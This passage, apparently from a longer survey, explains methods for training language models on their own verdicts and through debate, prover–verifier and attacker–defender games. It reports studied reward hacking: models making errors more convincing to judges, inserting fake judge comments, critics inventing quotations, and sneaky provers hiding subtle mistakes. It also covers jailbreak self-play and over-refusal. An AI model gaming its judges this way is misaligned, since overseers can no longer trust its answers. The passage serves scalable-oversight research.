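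Lu and colleagues reproduced the self-rewarding method, starting from the Llama 3 8B base model. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 dialogues and then on 1,500 examples with human ratings, which taught it to grade. In each of two self-rewarding rounds, the model wrote four responses per prompt and graded each response three times.

| Stage | MT-Bench | IFEval | Grades that exactly match human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
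| Base model | 1.86 | 26.43 | – |
| After the dialogues | 5.46 | 41.59 | 5.08% |
| After the rating examples | 5.48 | 40.85 | 28.44% |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 5.54 | 41.77 | 29.19% |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 5.58 | 41.96 | 27.87% |

The dialogues account for 97% of the improvement on MT-Bench, and two rounds of self-judging added only 0.10 points. The judge did not become more accurate. This is one small reproduction, so it doesn't show how well the method can work, but human values clearly entered this model mostly through the 4,700 examples.

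### Questions about an answer

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used no such examples. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model in the strict sense. Their method, RLME, shows the judge a problem with a full solution and asks a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" If question $q_k$ has the desired answer $a_k$ and weight $w_k$, the reward is

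$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,\log p(a_k\mid x,y,q_k)$$

The model writes six solutions to each problem. Those that score above the group's average become more likely, and the others less likely.

On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as a reward for matching the true answer did. The scoring program counts only answers that the model puts in a box, so part of the rise probably comes from the model learning to box its answers.

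The wording of the question used to judge answers changed what the model learned. In one experiment, the training prompts included the correct answer, and the test prompts included a random wrong one. Models trained to match the true answer, or to get a "yes" to "Is the answer correct?", mostly produced reasoning that supported whatever answer the prompt contained. A third model, trained with a question about whether the solution followed logically from the problem even if its answer was wrong, solved over 80% of the test problems.

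Another experiment added a question about whether a passage supported the model's answer. Compared with training on exact matches alone, this raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, a benchmark where the right answer follows the passage even when the passage contradicts common knowledge. On the kinds of reading questions used in training, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because of one dataset that requires arithmetic and counting. This trade-off depends on the judging questions and weights that people choose.

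### Verdicts that fit together

A model that judges one answer at a time can contradict itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead search for a consistent set of verdicts. Their method, ICM, gives a pretrained model a list of claims $x_i$, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for the true-or-false labels $y_i$ that maximise

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled claims}\big)-(\text{number of contradictions})$$

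The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second term prevents contradictory labels, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. It also makes it harder to score well by giving every claim the same label, which almost always happened on one of the tasks when this term was left out.

The search starts with eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, so that it doesn't get stuck. The model then trains on the final labels.

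Wen and colleagues used Llama base models in the strict sense. The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from three sources:

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this GSM8K solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
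| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The labels in the third row came from one person per example, and the test answers came from a vote of four people. On the blog task, people were right only about 60% of the time, so their labels would have limited the model's performance.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels, starting from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so preference leakage is possible. Nobody reports how people would have rated the two assistants.

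Simpler methods come close to these results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues looked for the parts of ICM that matter. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Much of the gain therefore comes from showing a base model what kind of answer to give. They also found that Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a stray space, which probably lowered the baseline scores, and that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaked information about the correct labels.

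Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. With over ten times as much training data, training on correct labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed.

### Consistent but wrong

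A model can give perfectly consistent verdicts while judging by the wrong criterion. Wen and colleagues built a set of paired poems in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the task description indicated this preference. If the model does not already associate a value with the words of the question, that value has to come from another source.

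In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when another pattern stands out more than the truth. Because ICM takes a lot of compute, they tested a prompting method that needs less and has similar accuracy, along with methods that judge answers using the model's internal activations. All used pretrained Llama 3.1 models. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. With extra punctuation, most lost less than 5.

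Almost every method sorted statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact by political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about arithmetic. These failures are hard to notice because the methods are most useful where nobody has the correct labels.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to moral judgments in four base models. On everyday norms, its labels agreed with human judgments at least 81% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, agreement rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which outcome was more pleasant. The raters for the pleasantness questions all came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The results suggest that base models have learned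 many common moral opinions, but they can't show that those opinions are right.

In a test of social bias, the models judged statements that a given group has a given human right. ICM reduced the error rate from 12.0% to 4.1%. But the test rewards affirming every statement, and ICM's score favours giving similar statements the same label, so the lower error rate may partly reflect uniform labelling rather than better moral judgment.

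### Sharpening

Judging its own answers cannot give a model information it doesn't already have. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain the gains from self-judging as *sharpening*, which means concentrating probability on the answers the model itself rates highly. They use "base model" for any starting model, including fine-tuned ones.

In the simplest case, the model is like the judge described earlier that prefers whatever it would have written itself. The reward is $r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the RLHF solution becomes

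$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the three answers about summer, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At $\beta=1$, sharpening squares these and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. At $\beta=0.2$, the wrong answer A reaches 98%. Sharpening thus imitates the model's own *prior*, its distribution before training, but exaggerates every difference.

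Sharpening helps when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. For example, a model might solve a problem correctly 40% of the time and otherwise make one of ten different mistakes, each 6% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises its accuracy to 82%. Math problems often fit this pattern, but when a question involves a popular misconception, the model may give one wrong answer more often than the right one.

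A model's most likely full response can be hard to find, even though any response is easy to score. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and starts with "A" 40% of the time, nearly always followed by the same continuation. Choosing the most likely word at each step produces a response with a probability of 6%, while the most likely response has a probability close to 40%. Sampling would find that response, and training on it makes the model produce it by default. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the response's probability, so a one-in-a-million response is impractical to find unless training deliberately explores.

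Huang and colleagues tested the idea without training. They sampled 50 responses from each of seven models and kept the most probable one. Accuracy was higher than when choosing the most likely token at each step in 24 of 42 combinations of model and task, and lower in 18. For Llama 3.2 3B, the relative change in accuracy ranged from a 15% fall on one task to a 127% rise on another.

A verdict can contain information that the probability of the answer does not. Suppose the model, asked whether each answer about summer is correct, says "yes" to A with probability 0.2, B with 0.5 and C with 0.9. With the logarithm of this probability as the reward and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is

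$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(\text{yes}\mid x,y)$$

which gives A 33%, B 42% and C 25%. C is now two and a half times as common as before, whereas the first kind of sharpening nearly eliminated it. The model ends up imitating the answers that it would accept. Self-judging therefore amounts to imitating the prior over answers only if the verdicts follow how likely the answers already were. The loss that Rentschler and Roberts give for RLME has no KL penalty, so training there does not stop at this mixture and can continue towards any text that gets a "yes".

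In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to whole sets of answers. They define coherence as the log-probability of the set, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. ICM has a closely related objective but predicts each label from all the others. According to Qiu et al., the pretrained model already contains the missing supervision.

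The main theorem covers training with some correct labels and a penalty on sets of answers that are improbable under a chosen prior. The prior closest to the true distribution in forward KL gives the best accuracy guarantee, and a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that distribution. Only a conjecture covers training with no labels. If a false belief is widespread in the pre-training text, the most coherent set of answers may well include it.

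### Training against the model's own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a model's judgments of its own answers can drift from the truth. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and trained with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. The model was not strictly a base model, but its accuracy was low because Zhou made it answer in a short format without its usual reasoning. Zhou also compared the final answers with the correct ones, but kept the results out of training.

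After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers instead of 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou also gave the wrong answers to other judges, none of which had taken part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

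These figures come from the run with the smallest effect on the three-family panel. Over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average. The newly accepted errors were shorter than the earlier ones, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain why they were accepted.

Training against the panel itself raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and a fourth judge that had no role in training also accepted wrong answers more often. Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, no ordinary voting rule can reject the most plausible errors.

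A control run supports the idea that the reward caused the effect. When the reward was for matching the true answer and everything else stayed the same, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. However, when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose significantly in only three of five runs.

Selection alone can produce the same gap. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate on real tests. When the judge chose from 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

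RLME eventually failed in a similar way. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and detached from the problems. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

Showing the judge the true answer for a small share of the training problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The policy has no information about which problems these are, so the answers work like a spot check. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few are enough. Raising the probability of a "yes" from 90% to 99% adds only 0.10 to the reward, while an exposed error with a "yes" probability of 0.1% brings a penalty of 6.9. Averaged over 100 problems, that penalty is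 0.07 per problem, nearly as much as the gain.

The two experiments seem to conflict. Both trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on GSM8K using the models' own verdicts as the reward, but only one made the model better at mathematics. The main difference is probably how much accuracy could improve. Rentschler and Roberts let the model reason its way to an answer. In Zhou's set-up, even rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by only about three points, so the easiest way to score higher was to make errors more convincing. RLME reached the same situation once its accuracy stopped rising. The two experiments also used different starting models and training algorithms, so this explanation needs a direct test.

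### Making the judge answer first

Zhou expresses the gap between pass rate and accuracy as

$$\text{gap}=(1-a)f-a\,m\;\le\;1-a$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and $m$ is the share of correct answers it rejects. Before training, this was about $0.79\times0.65-0.21\times0.04\approx0.51$. The upper limit simply reflects that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. What the experiment adds is how close training comes to it. With an accuracy of 21% at the start, the limit was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74. When the model could reason and started at 84%, the limit was 0.16 and the gap 0.09.

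When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. The proposed fix requires the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This reduced the acceptance rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Zhou concludes that the judge had been *anchored*, meaning that the answer it saw influenced its own.

If a judge solves each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate on those problems is therefore at most its own error rate, which here was about 7%. When Zhou used such a judge's verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but accuracy still did not rise.

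The error rate was low because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the format limited the policy to about 20%. That advantage is unusual, and a model at the limit of its ability does not have it. On the coding problems, having the judge answer first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

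The repaired reward is also a form of sharpening. An answer's average reward is the probability that the judge would independently give the same answer. Training therefore favours the judge's most common answer, which helps only when that answer is right.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

People usually defend self-judging by citing the generation–verification gap described earlier. RLME's results offer some support for this argument. A frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, which began at about 30% accuracy, was nearly as useful a judge as the continually improving model. Changing the judge also affected the results less than changing the model being trained, although accuracy eventually declined with two of the judges.

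In Zhou's results, by contrast, judging was harder than solving unless the model solved the problem first. The same Qwen3 model could solve 93% of the problems, but when shown wrong answers produced by training, it accepted about nine in ten. Judging is not reliably easy in programming either. The 1.7-billion-parameter model accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, and an 8-billion-parameter judge accepted 26% of them.

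A judge that is useful at the start of training can be unreliable by the end. Before training, Zhou's judge accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, which is enough to guide a model that can still improve. After training, the difference was 6 points. The defence of self-judging is therefore best supported early in training, or where the judge has an independent check such as a known answer or a program's test results. For open-ended work such as letters of condolence, which have no final answer to match, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to criteria before reading the response, but has not yet tested this.

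## Games with opposed roles: debate, provers and attackers

A judge may accept a plausible mistake because nothing draws attention to it, so researchers have tried having a second copy of the model look for mistakes. The two copies have different roles and opposed rewards, whereas in a symmetric preference game both answer the prompt. The designer tries to set the rewards so that honest or safe behaviour is the winning strategy.

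### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following game:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the debate and decides which debater said the most useful true thing.
5. Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning.

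Once training is over, the model can answer questions without holding a debate.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side has a reply that would change the judge's mind again. Strong debaters pick out the line of argument that decides the question, so the judge doesn't need to hear every argument.

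The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. They compare debate to AlphaZero, where the rules of Go serve as the judge. A novice can't tell whether a single move is good, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

They also make an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast program $H$. A model that imitates $H$ can answer only the questions that $H$ already answers, a class known as P. If $H$ instead checks answers that the model proposes, the model can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the class NP. In a debate about a question $q$, the first debater can force a win exactly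 when

$$\exists x_0\;\forall x_1\;\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots)=1$$

The first debater has a winning strategy if it has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, for every reply $x_1$, it has a further statement $x_2$, and so on until the judge $H$ rules in its favour. Debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes.

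For example, a debate can settle how many prime numbers there are up to a trillion. The first debater states the total and the count for each half of the range, which must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The debaters repeat this on the chosen half until, after about 40 halvings, a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. A false total always loses to a perfect opponent, so at equilibrium the first debater states the true total.

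This guarantee holds only if the judge rules correctly on the last small step and accepts what follows from it. Irving and colleagues worry that people may instead keep their prior beliefs. Debate is still a preference objective, so if the judge has a bias that no argument can shift, the winning answer will share it. Training may also never settle, because two honest debaters could forget how to refute lies, and lying would then start to win again. Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only answers to questions like those in training, and Irving and colleagues expect to need other methods for unfamiliar situations.

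"AI safety via debate" tested the game on images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its digit in advance. A search algorithm chose the debaters' pixels, so the experiment didn't test whether models could learn to play the game through training.

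### Obfuscated arguments

The complexity result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater splits its claim into two parts, that the number has no factor below some value $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The honest debater knows that one part must be false, but it would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take far too long.

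Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that people can build *obfuscated arguments* on ordinary physics questions. The dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a relevant subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. Eventually the argument contains a false step, but neither debater knows where, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. A long honest argument looks nearly the same, because the opponent can always say it must contain a mistake somewhere.

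Barnes and Christiano had already found ways to counter several other tricks. For example, a debater can use an ambiguous phrase and later choose whichever meaning suits it, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it used the phrase. They had no fix for obfuscation. They concluded that people can trust an argument from a debate only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

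### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

*Doubly-efficient debate* avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole argument to be written out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that the side with the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument a person can follow may be far too long to write out, even when the model's own computation is short. Breaking the argument into parts and examining only some of them makes obfuscation possible again.

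*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still breaks a claim into parts but changes the opponent's job. A *prover* divides its claim into subclaims, and an *estimator* gives each one a probability $\hat p$ of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that $\hat p$ is too low or too high. The reward for betting "too low" is $z-\hat p$, where $z$ is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and the reward for betting "too high" is $\hat p-z$. The estimator's later answers settle the early bets, and a person settles the last one.

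Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. A bet that 90% is too low wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so it averages zero, and so does a bet that 90% is too high. The estimator can therefore resist an obfuscated argument without finding the flaw.

However, a dishonest estimator could also assign 90% to ten subclaims that are all true. The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with $\rho=4$. A true claim supported only by unstable arguments will lose.

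For an argument with $d$ levels of subclaims, an honest prover can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, while a prover that answers correctly only a fraction $a$ of the time can earn at most about $a/\rho^{d+1}$ against a suitable estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use these bounds to show that the prover answers nearly all questions correctly at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The theorem requires that the prover can answer all its own subclaims, that a stable argument exists, and that the final human judgment is correct.

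The margin may be too small to train on. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, while a single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1. The estimator in the proof also needs about eight times as much computation for each extra subclaim per level. The result has changed since 2025 because an earlier version's main theorem relied on a mistaken definition of stability. A July 2026 version corrects it.

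### Training models to debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama debaters with a variant of DPO. The debaters argued over questions about texts that they could read but the judge, another language model, could not. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael reported that the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger. None of the baselines had this effect, including *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. The debaters' advantage over the judge was access to the text, so the result may not extend to debaters whose advantage is greater capability.

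Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that harder case at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote a solution as the *generator* and a short criticism of it as the *critic*. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1-r$. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure the results, but not in either kind of training.

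| Payoff | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Match with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on correct answers. The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy and the judge's reliability fell, but with a critic both held up for much longer. This matters on tasks with no answer key, where a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

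The solutions explain part of the difference. In the baseline, the generator learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. It did not learn this trick when it trained with a critic. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. It did this even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because the payoff rewarded it only for winning.

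Some simpler changes failed. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, as in a preference game, led to faster reward hacking than the baseline, and critics that did not train alongside the generator gave no improvement. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the two roles against each other and found no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

The result depends on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic came to write long messages and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this outcome by default. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, debate training raised accuracy on easier mathematics problems, but the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the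 critic began to invent quotations. Letting the generator reply restored much of the lost accuracy, although its replies relied on capital letters and accusations. This behaviour is some way from the equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth.

The payoff can still override bad instructions. Kenton and colleagues prompted the generator to give wrong answers, and training restored its accuracy to roughly the usual peak. They call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a learned aim.

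### Who should judge a debate

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) finds, in tests without any training, that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Judges can also learn the task by training on debates about questions with known answers, as the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes.

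People may meet the second condition more often than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate itself about little-known scientific and technological developments, and chose human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
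| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, with votes weighted | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people, but guessing would score 50% on these questions, so 57.6% is still a weak signal. Random errors average out over many debates, but debaters will learn in training to exploit any error they can cause on purpose. Panels of judges could help if their members make different mistakes. Weighted voting did help people, but no form of voting or discussion significantly improved the accuracy of groups of language models. In groups of copies of one model, a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than an incorrect one did, even when the correct minority was more confident.

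### Provers and verifiers

A *prover–verifier game* is meant to produce solutions that a weaker reader can check unaided, whereas a debate ends with a verdict. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) played this game at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. One large model, the *prover*, had to write solutions that a much smaller *verifier* would accept. In the helpful role its solutions had to be correct, and in the sneaky role they had to be incorrect.

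Each round began by training the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against the new verifier. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

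A solution fits the helpful role if its final answer is right, and the sneaky role if that answer is wrong. An alternative that prioritized fitting the role over convincing the verifier worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles then developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover on correct answers alone. This gave the highest accuracy, but the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes on these than on the untrained model's. In the prover–verifier game, the helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds, and the contractors checked its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as readable as the untrained model's and correct much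 more often, though not as often as after training on correctness alone. They call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and the contractors caught fewer of them in later rounds, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The verifier became harder to fool. When its training compute was 1% of the prover's, none of three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. A verifier with a hundredth of that compute made training unstable. One as large as the prover did not become more robust, and it led to solutions that people found hard to read.

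At the game's ideal equilibrium, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. This requires a verifier that can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and correct answers to train it on. Debate needs no answer key during training, so the two methods suit different problems. The guarantee covers only the final answer, so a solution can pass even if its reasoning is faulty or doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

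### Attackers and defenders

Safety training usually alternates between finding prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to resist them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two steps in a method called Self-RedTeam. The same model acts as the *attacker*, which rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the *defender*, which responds to it. In each role, the model first reasons in private. A classifier, WildGuard, then labels the request and the response each as harmful or harmless, and labels whether the response is a refusal.

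The defender gains $h$ for a harmless response and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for the reverse. The attacker's payoff is the opposite:

| Request | Response | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | $h+f$ |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | $h-f$ |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | $h+f$ |
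| Harmless | Refusal | $h-f$ |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | $-h+f$ |

The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses needlessly. It also earns a bonus for keeping the intent of the original request, so that the defender keeps seeing both harmful and harmless requests.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe at any Nash equilibrium of a simpler version, in which an unsafe response scores −1 and a refusal at least 0. Suppose the defender responded unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could then send only that prompt and hold the defender's payoff to −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. With the full payoff, the argument works only if $h$ is larger than $f$, because otherwise a harmful answer to a harmless request would score at least as well as a refusal.

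The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but a language model samples its responses. With sampling, the same argument guarantees only that the defender's average score on each prompt is at least zero. If a good answer scores 1 and an unsafe one −1, a defender that responds unsafely to some prompt 40% of the time still averages 0.2 on it. An attacker that can hold the defender's average to zero with a different prompt gains nothing by switching to this one, so the unsafe responses do not break the equilibrium.

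In the simpler version, a defender that refuses everything can also be at equilibrium, so Liu and colleagues added harmless requests to the training. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier labels every response correctly. If it labels a harmful answer harmless, the attacker gets no reward for provoking that answer, and training leaves the weakness in place. If it labels a harmless answer harmful, the attacker is rewarded for provoking it, which pushes the defender towards needless refusals.

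### Safety and over-refusal after Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models and a fifth whose safety training had been removed. They mixed in supervised fine-tuning on each model's own earlier answers to harmless prompts. The table shows results before and after training. The first two columns come from WildJailbreak, which contains both requests written to get past a model's safeguards and harmless requests that resemble them. XSTest also contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

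| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety training removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

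For the four ordinary models, harmful requests succeeded much less often, while over-refusal rose slightly on one test and fell slightly on the other. The fifth model became far safer but refused many more harmless requests. Part of the improvement would have come from any safety training. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained as a defender against a fixed set of requests, 50.5% of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 37.2% after self-play. The self-play model answered 96.9% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on fixed requests.

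The payoff does not measure how good a harmless answer is. Without the supervised fine-tuning, the same Qwen model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With it, the rate rose to 38.1%. A version without private reasoning kept its win rate without the fine-tuning, but the Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way answered only 52.8% of harmless requests. Much of the trained model's usefulness therefore depends on imitating its earlier answers and on the format of its reasoning.

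The gains also appear when judges other than WildGuard score the responses, so they reflect more than a fit to WildGuard's scoring. But the models are still far from the equilibrium. An automated attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns succeeded against the Qwen model 66% of the time after training, compared with 76% before. The training game has only one turn, so its equilibrium guarantees nothing about longer conversations. The equilibrium also doesn't cover other parts of alignment, such as whether the model's harmless answers are true.

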